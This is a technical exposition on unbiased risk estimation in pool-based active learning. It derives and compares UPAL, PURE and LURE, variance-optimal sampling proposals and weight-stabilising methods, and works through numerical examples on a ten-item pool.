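In a stream, every arrival is a fresh draw from the whole population, so each weighted loss is an unbiased estimate on its own. In a fixed pool, the learner cannot pick an item again once it has a label, so from the second draw onwards the proposal covers only part of the pool.

Write $q_m(n)$ for the probability that the proposal gives to item $n$ at step $m$, and $i_m$ for the item that comes up. The weight that worked for a single draw is $w_m = 1/(N q_m(i_m))$. At step $m$ the probabilities still cancel, but only over the items that have no label yet:

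$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_m \mathcal{L}_{i_m}\,\big|\,i_1,\dots,i_{m-1}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \text{ unlabelled}} \mathcal{L}_n = \hat{R} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\mathcal{L}_{i_t}.$$

The average of each weighted draw is too low by the amount that the items already labelled contribute to the pool average $\hat{R}$. In the pool of ten, the first weighted draw averages 0.26, which equals $\hat{R}$. If that draw was a hard item, the losses of the remaining nine items sum to 1.7 and the second weighted draw averages 0.17. If it was an easy item, the second averages 0.25. The first draw is hard with probability 0.8 and easy with probability 0.2, so the second averages $0.8 \times 0.17 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.186$ overall, and the mean of the two draws averages 0.223 instead of 0.26.

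Dividing by the number of items still in the pool instead of by $N$ does not fix this. The second draw then estimates the average loss of the nine remaining items, which is lower than the average of all ten if the learner has removed a hard one. The two-draw estimate becomes 0.233.

The shortfall is small when the labelled items hold a small share of the pool's total loss. If a learner labels 100 random items out of 100,000, the shortfall from using stream weights is negligible. But if it favours hard items, the labelled share of the loss grows faster than the labelled share of the pool. In the pool of ten, one hard item accounts for 35% of the total loss. More data does not reduce the shortfall if the labelled share stays the same. Even with uniform selection, stream weights give about three quarters of the true average when half of a large pool is labelled, and about half of the true average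 when the whole pool is labelled.

### Sampling with replacement

One way out is to put each item back after drawing it. Ganti and Gray (2011), in *UPAL*, did this in what they describe as the first unbiased algorithm for pools. In each round, UPAL spreads its probabilities over the entire pool and draws one item. If the item already has a label, UPAL reuses it. Otherwise it buys one. After $t$ rounds the estimate is

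$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{1}{N q_\tau(i_\tau)}\,\mathcal{L}_{i_\tau},$$

and because every round covers all $N$ items, the single-draw argument applies to each of them. Ganti and Gray considered forbidding repeats but warned that the estimate might then be biased.

UPAL gives each item a probability of at least $1/(N t^{1/4})$ in round $t$ and divides the rest according to how uncertain the current classifier is about each label. The first draw is therefore uniform. UPAL assigns half of the probability by uncertainty in round 16 and nine tenths in round 10,000.

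A drawback of drawing with replacement is that items can repeat. If the ten-item proposal stayed the same for a second draw, that draw would return the first item again 32.5% of the time. A repeat needs no new label, but it uses up a round, and Farquhar and colleagues object that retraining a model on duplicates is either wasteful or impossible, depending on the setting. The user also cannot easily predict how many labels a given number of rounds will require, a question that Ganti and Gray left open. Even after UPAL has obtained every label in the pool, the estimate remains random because it depends on how often each item was drawn.

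The theory is weaker than it looks, too. For linear models with squared loss, and assuming that the true relation is linear, Ganti and Gray prove that the learner's risk exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N}{\sqrt{T}}\left(d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)\right)$$

after $T$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. (Farquhar and colleagues say this result requires noiseless labels, but it allows bounded noise with mean zero.) The second term only becomes small when $T$ is much larger than $N^2$. For a pool of 1,000 items, that means well over a million rounds. By then the minimum probability alone would have made UPAL draw each item more than 40 times on average, so it would almost certainly own every label. The guarantee arrives only when there is nothing left to save.

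In their experiments, Ganti and Gray used a much lower minimum probability of $1/(Nt)$ and compared the methods' test errors over the first 300 labels. On handwritten threes and fives and on the Statlog dataset, UPAL clearly beat passive learning and roughly matched an older method that selects items in batches without correcting the bias. On abalone data, passive learning was better at first, and on white wine data it beat every active method. To isolate the effect of the weights, Ganti and Gray also ran a learner that picks unlabelled items uniformly at random and does not weight them. This should be equivalent to passive learning, yet it did much worse than their passive learner on both the abalone and the wine data. Some other difference between the implementations must have affected the results, which makes it hard to credit UPAL's gains to its weights.

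### Adding back the known losses

Sampling without replacement makes the weighted loss too low by the contribution of the labelled items. But the learner has their labels, so it can compute that contribution and add it back. Farquhar and colleagues build their plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE, on this observation. At step $m$ they form

$$a_m = w_m\mathcal{L}_{i_m} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_{i_1}+\dots+\mathcal{L}_{i_{m-1}}}{N}, \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{N q_m(i_m)}.$$

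The first part estimates what the unlabelled items contribute to the pool average, using one new label. The second part is the exact contribution of the items labelled earlier. Given the earlier draws, the first part has expectation $\hat{R}$ minus the second part, so $a_m$ has expectation $\hat{R}$. This holds after any sequence of earlier draws, so the proposal can adapt to the labels as they come in.

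Each $a_m$ is thus an unbiased estimate by itself, and PURE is their average:

$$\tilde{R}_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{a_1+\dots+a_M}{M} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(w_m + \frac{M-m}{N}\right)\mathcal{L}_{i_m}.$$

The second form collects the coefficients of each loss. The loss from step $m$ appears once with weight $w_m$ and again with weight $1/N$ in each of the $M-m$ later terms.

Survey statisticians had found the same construction in the 1950s. Kool, van Hoof and Welling needed unbiased estimates for models that make discrete random choices. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), they too summed the terms they already knew and weighted one new draw to represent the rest. They later realised that this matched the estimators in Raj's *Some Estimators in Sampling with Varying Probabilities without Replacement* (1956). Active learning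 adds a proposal that changes with each new label.

### Levelling the weights

PURE is unbiased but treats early and late draws unequally. Suppose the learner selects uniformly, so that $q_m(n) = 1/(N-m+1)$ for each of the $N-m+1$ items left. The ordinary average would be fine here, and one would hope for a weight of 1 on every loss. PURE's weights are instead

$$\frac{N-m+1}{N}+\frac{M-m}{N} = 1+\frac{M-2m+1}{N}.$$

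If the learner labels all ten items in the pool in random order, the first item gets a weight of 1.9 and the last gets 0.1. The weighted average usually misses the true average even though the learner has every label.

The levelled estimator, LURE, fixes this by reweighting the same terms $a_m$. It multiplies each $a_m$ by a constant $c_m$, then divides the sum of these products by the sum of the constants. The result is still unbiased, provided that the constants depend only on $N$, $M$ and $m$, and not on which items were drawn. Farquhar and colleagues choose the $M$ constants so that the total weight $v_m$ on the loss from step $m$ averages 1 at every step.

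Collecting terms as before, the total weight is

$$v_m = w_m c_m + \frac{c_{m+1}+\dots+c_M}{N}.$$

The average of $w_m$ does not depend on the proposal. Each of the $N-m+1$ remaining items comes up with probability $q_m(n)$ and then has weight $1/(N q_m(n))$, so it adds $1/N$, and the average is $(N-m+1)/N$. Requiring $v_m$ to average 1 therefore gives $M$ equations:

$$\frac{N-m+1}{N}\,c_m + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=m+1}^{M}c_t = 1, \qquad m = 1,\dots,M.$$

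We can solve them from the end. For $m=M$ the sum is empty, so $c_M = N/(N-M+1)$. Subtracting the equation for $m+1$ from the one for $m$ gives

$$c_m = \frac{N-m-1}{N-m+1}\,c_{m+1}.$$

Applying this repeatedly, most factors cancel, which leaves

$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)}.$$

These constants sum to $M$. They increase with $m$, which makes sense because a later $a_m$ contains more exact losses, so less of the pool has to be estimated. For two draws from the pool of ten, the constants are $8/9$ and $10/9$.

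Substituting $c_m$ into the expression for $v_m$ gives the estimator in the form people use:

$$\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{v_1\mathcal{L}_{i_1}+\dots+v_M\mathcal{L}_{i_M}}{M}, \qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m(i_m)}-1\right), \qquad u_m = \frac{1}{N-m+1}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ the number of labels, $m$ the position in the sequence, and $\mathcal{L}_{i_m}$ the evaluated model's loss on the item drawn at that position. That item had probability $q_m(i_m)$ under the proposal and would have had probability $u_m$ under uniform selection. The expression in brackets is positive if the item was less likely to be drawn than under uniform selection, and negative if it was more likely. The fraction in front shrinks the correction as the labelled set approaches the whole pool.

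Under uniform selection, the expression in brackets is zero, so every weight is 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. When $M = N$, the fraction in front is zero, so every weight is again 1 and LURE equals $\hat{R}$ for any proposal. (At the last position the fraction is $0/0$. The constants $c_N = N$ and $w_N = 1/N$ still give a weight of 1, but code has to treat this as a special case.) PURE has neither property and usually has higher variance.

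### Two draws from the pool of ten

With $N=10$ and $M=2$, the first weight is $1+\frac{8}{9}\left(\frac{1}{10q}-1\right)$. A hard item, with $q=0.4$, gets a weight of $1/3$, and an easy item, with $q=0.025$, gets $11/3$.

At the second draw, the fraction in front is 1, so the weight simplifies to $1/(9q)$. After a hard first draw, the other hard item has probability $2/3$ and weight $1/6$, while each easy item has probability $1/24$ and weight $8/3$. After an easy first draw, each hard item has probability about 0.410 and weight about 0.27, while each remaining easy item has probability about 0.026 and weight about 4.33.

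| Order of the draws | Probability | Naive estimate | Stream weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, hard | 0.533 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Hard, easy | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.278 | 0.283 |
| Easy, hard | 0.164 | 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.305 |
| Easy, easy | 0.036 | 0.1 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Most runs label two hard items, which gives a naive estimate of 0.9. LURE gives 0.225 for the same two labels. In effect, it treats them as a small part of a pool whose other items are easier, although none of those easier items were labeled.

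The weights average 1 at each position, but in a single run they need not add up to $M$. They sum to 0.5 when both items are hard and to 8 when both are easy, so LURE can be wrong even for a model whose loss never varies. The alternative model from earlier, with a loss of 0.3 on every item, gets an estimate of 0.075 after two hard draws and 1.2 after two easy ones. A learner choosing between the two models with these two labels would still pick the alternative, which is worse, in 53% of runs, because it looks better after two hard draws (0.075 against 0.225). Both estimates are right on average, but two labels are far too few to rely on that.

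In the table, labelling one hard and one easy item gives 0.283 or 0.305, depending on which came first, although the learner ends up with the same information. Murthy addressed this problem for surveys in 1957 by averaging the estimate over all the orders in which the same items could have been selected, weighted by the probability of each order. In the pool of ten, this changes both PURE and LURE to 0.292 for one item of each kind. Kool and colleagues independently derived a special case of Murthy's estimator and showed that such averaging never increases the variance. The averaging is practical when the selection probabilities follow from one fixed set of numbers. An active learner that retrains after each label would have to compute the selection probabilities it would have used in every other order, and twenty labels can be ordered in more than $10^{18}$ ways.

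### What has to be true for the correction to work

As in a stream, each unlabelled item must have a non-zero probability of selection at every step. The correction also requires recording each chosen item's selection probability when it is chosen, since this usually cannot be reconstructed later.

Non-zero probabilities are enough for LURE to be unbiased, but consistency requires stronger conditions. Farquhar and colleagues prove consistency when the pool and the labelled set grow in proportion, with the pool always larger. Their proof assumes that the squared loss has a finite average and that no remaining item's probability falls below $\beta/N$ for some fixed $\beta>0$. This lower bound caps $w_m$ at $1/\beta$. Without such a cap, a few items with tiny probabilities could keep the estimate from converging.

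The evaluated model must not depend on which items the learner sampled, because the proof treats each $\mathcal{L}_n$ as a fixed number that sampling reveals but does not change. Training the model on the labelled items introduces overfitting bias, which LURE does not remove. A later section covers training that minimises LURE. The model that supplies the selection scores can be retrained after every label, as long as it is not the model being evaluated.

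The same condition applies to anything else inside the average. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, keep LURE's weights but change what they multiply. They use a cheap predictor to guess a label for every item in the pool, and compute the evaluated model's loss against these guesses. Call this proxy loss $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_n$ and its pool average $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$. They replace $\mathcal{L}_n$ with

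$$\mathcal{L}_n - \lambda\left(\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_n - \bar{\mathcal{L}}\right).$$

The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so the target doesn't change. The estimate is still unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however bad the guesses are. If the user instead estimates the best $\lambda$ from the actively chosen labels, the numbers being averaged depend on the sample, which makes the estimate biased again. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that this bias vanishes as the number of labels grows.

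The final assumption is that the pool is a random sample of the population. Without it, LURE is still unbiased for the pool average $\hat{R}$, but $\hat{R}$ is not unbiased for the population risk $r$. If all the cameras in a nature reserve are beside paths, for example, LURE corrects for which pictures the experts labelled but not for where the cameras were placed.

### Making a top-score rule random

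A rule that always takes the top-scoring item breaks the first condition at every step, but Farquhar and colleagues describe two easy ways to turn such a rule into a proposal.

The softmax makes each item's probability grow exponentially with its score $s_n$:

$$q_m(n) = \frac{e^{T s_n}}{\sum_{j \text{ unlabelled}} e^{T s_j}}.$$

The constant $T$ sets how closely the draw follows the scores. At $T=0$ selection is uniform, and as $T$ grows the top item takes nearly all the probability. (Farquhar and colleagues call $T$ a temperature, although by the usual convention a higher temperature means more randomness.) The right value depends on the scale of the scores. In their experiments with neural networks, they settled on $T = 10{,}000$. At that setting, if two scores differ by 0.0005, the higher-scoring item is about 148 times as likely to be drawn, compared with only 1.6 times at $T=1{,}000$.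 Values from 1,000 to 20,000 gave broadly similar results. When the probabilities were simply proportional to the scores, selection was too close to uniform to show either the drawbacks or the benefits of active learning.

A practitioner can also get a softmax draw by adding noise to the scores. They multiply each score by $T$, add $-\ln(-\ln u)$ with a fresh random $u$ between 0 and 1 for each item, and take the item with the largest result. Kool and colleagues describe this trick, which they credit to earlier work, and extend it to several items. The items with the $k$ largest results, in decreasing order, have the same distribution as $k$ softmax draws without replacement. This is convenient for a learner that sends experts a batch of items at a time and retrains only afterwards. Computing the weights still requires the probability of each draw, which is the item's original softmax probability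 divided by one minus the sum of the original probabilities of the items drawn before it.

The other method borrows from epsilon-greedy exploration, a simple technique in which a program usually takes the best-looking option but occasionally tries one at random. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the learner takes the top-scoring item, and with probability $\epsilon$ it picks uniformly from everything unlabelled. If $R = N-m+1$ items remain, then

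$$q_m(n) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon+\epsilon/R & \text{for the top-scoring item,}\\ \epsilon/R & \text{for every other item.}\end{cases}$$

The top item's probability includes $\epsilon/R$ because the uniform pick can also select it. In a test with linear regression, Farquhar and colleagues used a pool of 101 points and set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. With these settings and a budget of 20 labels, LURE gives the first item selected a weight of about 0.2 if it has the top score and about 8.3 otherwise.

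Mixing in a uniform share also works for proposals that are already random. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do this to guarantee that no probability reaches zero. Every remaining item then has a probability of at least $\epsilon/R$, so no LURE weight can exceed $1/\epsilon$. With the softmax, the weights have no such limit unless the scores stay within a known range, and an item with a very low score can get an enormous weight on the rare occasion that it is drawn. The next section covers how to choose the proposal that makes the estimate vary least.

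Farquhar and colleagues observe that estimates of information-based scores are often so noisy that a learner taking the highest one is in effect sampling from an implicit proposal. This may spread the labels more widely, but the weights cannot be computed because the sampling probabilities are unknown. Sampling from a softmax over the same noisy scores avoids this problem, because the learner can calculate the probabilities from the scores.

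### Items that can never be chosen

Sometimes a learner excludes items on purpose, for instance because a filter discards recordings below a certain volume. Let $I$ be the set of items whose probability is zero at every step. If the user applies the formulas anyway, with $N$ still counting the whole pool, PURE and LURE have the same expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{R}_{\text{PURE}}\right] = r - \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n\in I}\mathcal{L}_n\right].$$

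The estimate comes out as if the model had no loss on the excluded items. Leaving out two easy items in the pool of ten lowers the average estimate from 0.26 to 0.24, while leaving out one hard item lowers it to 0.17. The user cannot calculate the error without labels for the excluded items, but if losses are between 0 and 1, the error is at most the excluded share of the pool. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a small bias of this kind may be acceptable if the user really wants a particular selection rule, though they think randomising the rule is generally better.

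A rule that always takes the top score excludes all but one item at each step, and the excluded set changes every time. Suppose it takes the two hard items from the pool of ten. Each has a selection probability of 1, their LURE weights are $1/5$ and $1/9$, and the estimate is 0.14 in every run. The naive estimate of 0.9 was far too high, and this one is little more than half the true value. Weights computed for a deterministic rule therefore replace an overestimate with an underestimate, which makes the model look better than it is.

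## What do the weights cost in variance?

LURE is unbiased for any proposal that leaves every unlabelled item a chance of selection, but how far a typical estimate lands from the truth depends on the proposal. For a single weighted draw from a fixed pool, the variance is the average squared value minus the square of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{\mathcal{L}_{i}}{N q_{i}}\right] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\mathcal{L}_n^2}{q_n} - \hat{R}^2 .$$

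In the pool of ten, the squared losses sum to $2 \times 0.81 = 1.62$ for the hard items and $8 \times 0.01 = 0.08$ for the easy ones. $\hat{R}^2$ is $0.0676$. The table compares three proposals.

| Probability of each hard item | Probability of each easy item | Variance of one weighted draw | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform) | 0.1 | $(1.62/0.1 + 0.08/0.1)/100 - 0.0676 = 0.1024$ | 0.32 |
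| 0.4 | 0.025 | $(1.62/0.4 + 0.08/0.025)/100 - 0.0676 = 0.0049$ | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1225 | $(1.62/0.01 + 0.08/0.1225)/100 - 0.0676 = 1.559$ | 1.25 |

The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws. Matching the variance of an average of 100 uniform draws therefore takes about 5 draws from the second proposal and about 1,500 from the third. The third proposal is unbiased but unhelpful, because 98 draws out of 100 pick an easy item and give an estimate of 0.08, while the other two give 9.

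### The proposal with the least variance

Only the sum in the formula depends on the proposal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the probabilities sum to one,

$$\left(\sum_{n}\mathcal{L}_n\right)^2 = \left(\sum_{n}\frac{\mathcal{L}_n}{\sqrt{q_n}}\sqrt{q_n}\right)^2 \le \sum_{n}\frac{\mathcal{L}_n^2}{q_n},$$

with equality exactly when $q_n$ is proportional to $\mathcal{L}_n$. (Losses are assumed non-negative.) At equality the variance is $\left(\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n\right)^2/N^2 - \hat{R}^2$, which is zero. In the pool of ten, the losses sum to 2.6, so each hard item gets a probability of $0.9/2.6 \approx 0.346$ and each easy one $0.1/2.6 \approx 0.038$. A hard item then contributes $0.9/(10 \times 0.346) = 0.26$ and an easy one $0.1/(10 \times 0.038) = 0.26$. Every draw gives the right answer.

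Theorem 7 of Farquhar and colleagues extends this to several draws without replacement. If each draw follows

$$q_m^*(n) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_n}{\sum_{j \text{ unlabelled}}\mathcal{L}_j},$$

then PURE and LURE both equal $\hat{R}$ exactly, for any number of labels. To see why, note that $w_m\mathcal{L}_{i_m}$ is now the total loss of the unlabelled items divided by $N$, whichever item comes up. Adding the known losses gives $a_m = \hat{R}$ at every step, and both estimators are averages of the $a_m$.

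Nobody can use this proposal in practice, because computing it requires the loss on every item, and therefore every label. Someone who had all the losses could just average them. The proposal is still useful as a target, because a proposal for estimating a model's loss should follow the losses as closely as the available predictions allow.

### When LURE varies less than the naive estimate

For a general proposal, Farquhar and colleagues show that

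$$\mathrm{Var}[\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mathcal{L}]}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left[w_m\mathcal{L}_{i_m}\,\big|\,\text{pool}, i_1,\dots,i_{m-1}\right]\right].$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}[\mathcal{L}]/N$ arises because the pool is a random sample, and it would remain even if the learner labelled everything. The sum is the variance added by labelling only part of the pool, and it is usually the larger term because $M$ is much smaller than $N$. The covariances between steps are zero because each $a_m$ has mean $\hat{R}$ whatever the earlier draws were. PURE has the same formula with every $c_m$ equal to 1.

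The naive estimate's variance has more parts. Like LURE, the naive estimate varies from pool to pool, usually by about as much or more. It also varies with the scatter of the unweighted losses, whereas LURE varies with the scatter of the weighted ones. The unweighted scatter is larger if the proposal is good, because high-loss items then have small weights and the products $w_m\mathcal{L}_{i_m}$ are nearly equal. On the first draw from the pool of ten, with hard items at 0.4, the unweighted loss has a variance of 0.1024 and the weighted loss 0.0049. Earlier draws add further variance by shifting the expected loss of the next one. Finally, the naive estimate's losses can be correlated across steps. Using up the hard items makes this correlation negative, but finding one high-loss item can help a learner find others, which makes it positive.

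Farquhar and colleagues conclude that LURE should typically vary less under a sensible proposal. That conclusion depends mostly on what counts as sensible. The next table gives the root mean squared error of both estimates after two labels from the pool of ten.

| Probability of each hard item on the first draw | Naive estimate | LURE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 (uniform) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
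| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

In the last row, with two labels, LURE removes the bias but has five times the error of the naive estimate. Both labelled items are easy in 96% of runs, so the naive estimate is nearly always 0.1 and is wrong by about the same amount each time. LURE is also too low in those runs, and it is right on average only because the remaining 4% give estimates above 4.

Variance depended on the proposal in the same way when measured on fixed models. For the linear function, where the selection rule used only the distance between points, the naive estimate had the lowest variance of the three estimators. For the neural network on digits, where the rule favoured informative labels, the variances were closer together and LURE's was the lowest.

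### Sampling from predicted losses

The obvious substitute for the ideal proposal is to predict each loss and sample in proportion to the predictions, but this is sensitive to prediction errors. Suppose a predictor is right about nine of the ten items but gives one hard item a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.9. That item's probability falls to 1/18, its weighted loss when drawn is 1.62, and the standard deviation of one draw is 0.33, which is no better than with uniform sampling.

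A better proposal also accounts for how uncertain the predictions are. Imberg, Jonasson and Axelson-Fisk (2020), in *Optimal sampling in unbiased active learning*, treat the unknown label as random, with the probabilities that the current model assigns to it. Minimising the expected variance then gives

$$q_n \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_n^2]} = \sqrt{\left(\text{predicted loss}\right)^2 + \text{variance of the prediction}}.$$

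Chu and colleagues had sampled in proportion to the expected loss itself. The difference matters for items whose loss is probably small but could be large. An item whose loss is certain to be 0.1 has the same expected loss as an item with a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 1, but the second should be sampled about three times as often.

If every prediction in the pool of ten has a standard error of 0.3, an item with a predicted loss of 0.9 is three times as likely to be drawn as one with a predicted loss of 0.1, instead of nine times. This lowers the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.27 with the misjudged item, but raises it from zero to 0.14 when all the predictions are right.

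In *Active sampling*, Imberg, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a procedure on this rule for simulated car crashes. Their "label" is the outcome of a simulation, and the goal is to estimate how much an automatic emergency brake reduces impact speed without running every combination of driver glance and braking. After each batch of simulations, they retrain a predictor, estimate its errors and update the proposal. The proposal is close to uniform when the predictor is poor and approaches the ideal as the predictions improve. In their experiments, treating the predictions as exact often performed poorly. They recommend measuring prediction errors on held-out data, because errors measured on the training data tend to be too small and leave some items with probabilities near zero. A bad predictor can raise the variance, but the weights still keep the estimate of a total unbiased.

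### Estimating a loss, estimating a gradient, and learning

A learner that trains by gradient descent needs the gradient of the average loss, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter. For one parameter $\phi$, the same argument gives a different best proposal:

$$q_m^{**}(n) \propto \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_n}{\partial\phi}\right|.$$

For a line through the origin, $\hat{y} = \phi x$, with squared loss, an item at $x = 0.1$ that the line misses by 3 has a loss of 9. Its gradient has size only $2 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, because changing the slope barely changes the prediction near the origin. An item at $x = 5$ that the line misses by 1 has a loss of 1 and a gradient of size 10. The first item should therefore be nine times as likely to be sampled as the second when estimating the loss, but the second should be almost 17 times as likely as the first when estimating the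 gradient.

Unlike losses, gradients can be negative, so even the ideal proposal usually leaves some variance. At the best-fitting parameters the gradients average zero, and the smallest possible variance of one draw is the square of their average absolute value. Farquhar and colleagues note that separate proposals for the positive and negative parts could in principle remove this variance. Each parameter also has its own best proposal, and the network in their digit experiments had about 80,000 parameters.

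A good gradient estimate is still not quite the goal of learning. An item may have a large gradient in a direction that hundreds of other items already pin down, so its label would hardly change the final model. The 2020 paper by Imberg and colleagues therefore asks which proposal gives the lowest expected loss after training with weights. For smooth losses and large samples, they find

$$q_n \propto \sqrt{s_n^{\top}H^{-1}s_n},$$

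where $s_n$ is the gradient of item $n$'s loss at the parameters that fit the whole pool best, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The vector $H^{-1}s_n$ is roughly how far the fitted parameters would move if the item counted slightly more, so the rule favours influential items. It too requires labels that the learner lacks, and in practice the learner replaces the quantity under the root with its expectation under the current model.

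Linear regression with equal noise everywhere makes the contrast plain. All items have the same expected squared loss under the true model, so the best practical proposal for estimating the loss is uniform. The best one for learning is

$$q_n \propto \sqrt{x_n^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_n},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the pool. The quantity under the root is the item's leverage, which is large when its input is extreme in a direction that few other inputs cover. It does not depend on the labels at all.

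Imberg and colleagues tested these rules with logistic regression on six datasets. They started from 25 random labels, added 25 at a time, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. Sampling by leverage beat random sampling on every dataset and measure. For classification, it reached the accuracy of random sampling with up to 23% fewer labels, though the median reduction was only 8%. Sampling in proportion to label uncertainty and the rule for estimating the loss both did worse than random sampling on nearly every measure for four of the six datasets.

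An unweighted learner that always picked the most uncertain items had the lowest error rates in the same tests, sometimes lower than those of a model trained on every label. But its predicted probabilities were often far too confident, and on four datasets it ranked the items and estimated their probabilities worse than random sampling did. The better rule therefore depends on whether the user wants class labels or probabilities.

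Later work has derived similar rules for other settings. For softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* (2023) gives one optimal proposal for when the labels are already known and another for when they are not. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best distribution of test inputs for a weighted estimate that combines cheap automatic ratings with human ones. It suggests applying the rule to coarse groups of inputs when single inputs are too complex to score, but leaves experiments for later.

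### Effective sample size

A common summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m w_m\right)^2}{\sum_m w_m^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted independent draws that would give the same variance if the losses were unrelated to the weights. It equals $M$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. When a learner labels all ten items in random order, the effective sample size is 7.5 with PURE's weights and 10 with LURE's.

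In active learning the losses are related to the weights, so the effective sample size can mislead. Over many draws with replacement from the pool of ten, it is about 31% of the draws when each hard item has a probability of 0.4, and about 38% when each has a probability of 0.01. The second proposal has the slightly higher effective sample size, although the standard deviation of its estimate is 18 times as large. The problem is worse in small samples. In two thirds of runs with 20 draws, the second proposal never picks a hard item, so all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the maximum of 20, and the estimate is 0.08. A low effective sample size is a useful warning that a few labels dominate, but the estimate can be inaccurate even when the effective sample size is high.

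### Keeping large weights under control

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. This reduces the variance but makes the estimate too low on average, because the items whose weights it reduces each represent many unlabelled items. With hard items at 0.01 and a cap of 2, a single draw has a root mean squared error of 0.28 instead of 1.25. But the clipped estimate averages 0.116 instead of 0.26, and more draws do not change that. Beyond about 70 draws, the unclipped estimate is more accurate.

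Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two smoother versions of the same trade. One raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that $\lambda = 0$ gives the naive estimate and $\lambda = 1$ the full correction. The other puts a mixture in the denominator, which for a pool gives the weight

$$\frac{1/N}{(1-\lambda)q_n + \lambda/N}.$$

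This can never exceed $1/\lambda$. Both versions accept some bias for stability, and the user has to choose $\lambda$.

Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of draws. A model with a loss of 0.3 on every item then always gets an estimate of 0.3, which plain weights and LURE do not ensure. The estimate also stays within the range of the observed losses. However, self-normalisation introduces a bias that can be severe at first but shrinks as draws accumulate. In the two-label example with hard items at 0.4, self-normalising LURE's weights again gives an estimate of 0.9 when both items drawn are hard, and the estimate averages 0.56.

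In large samples, the variance of a self-normalised estimate depends on how far each loss is from the average, so the best proposal is proportional to $|\mathcal{L}_n - \hat{R}|$. A proposal that closely follows the losses no longer has an advantage.

Mixing a uniform share $\epsilon$ into the proposal keeps every probability above zero. It changes the draws as well as the weights, so the estimate stays unbiased. The average squared value of a weighted draw is then at most $1/\epsilon$ times what it would be under uniform sampling, but the learner loses part of the gain from a good proposal. The table shows root mean squared errors after 100 draws with replacement from the pool of ten.

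| Method | Each hard item at 0.4 | Each hard item at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.007 | 0.125 |
| Weights clipped at 2 | 0.040 | 0.146 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| Half uniform ($\epsilon = 0.5$), plain weights | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Mixing does best of the three remedies in both columns, but it has to be in place before labelling starts. Clipping and self-normalisation can be applied to a sample already collected, but neither can make up for hard items that the sample missed. Under the second proposal, every method in the table is less accurate than plain random sampling.

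## When do weights change the model that training finds?

Training uses the average loss only to compare parameters, so a biased average does harm only if it changes which parameters have the lowest average loss. Whether it does depends on how well the model can fit the data. For example, suppose a population has three equally common inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and each input's label is its square. A learner has labeled a large sample, choosing the inputs with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so the importance weight is about 0.74 for inputs 0 and 1, and 3.33 for input 2. The table shows the least-squares results.

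| Model and training data | Fitted function | Mean squared error on the labelled items | Mean squared error on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, whole population | $2x - 0.33$ | | 0.22 |
| Line, labelled items without weights | $1.63x - 0.21$ | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Line, labelled items with weights | $2x - 0.33$ | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic, with or without weights | $x^2$ | 0 | 0 |

No line passes through all three points. Without weights, the fitted line misses by 0.95 at the input 2, which is rare in the sample, and gets closer to the other two points. It has lower error than the population line on the labelled items but higher error on the population. Weights give the input 2 the same share it has in the population, which restores the population line. The quadratic passes through all three points, so weights do not change it.

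The quadratic contains the true relation and fits every training example exactly. These two properties usually don't occur together when labels are noisy. A model that contains the true relation will normally miss noisy labels by a little, whereas a large neural network can fit every label, including the noise. Weights tend to matter little in both cases, but for different reasons.

### Models that contain the true relation

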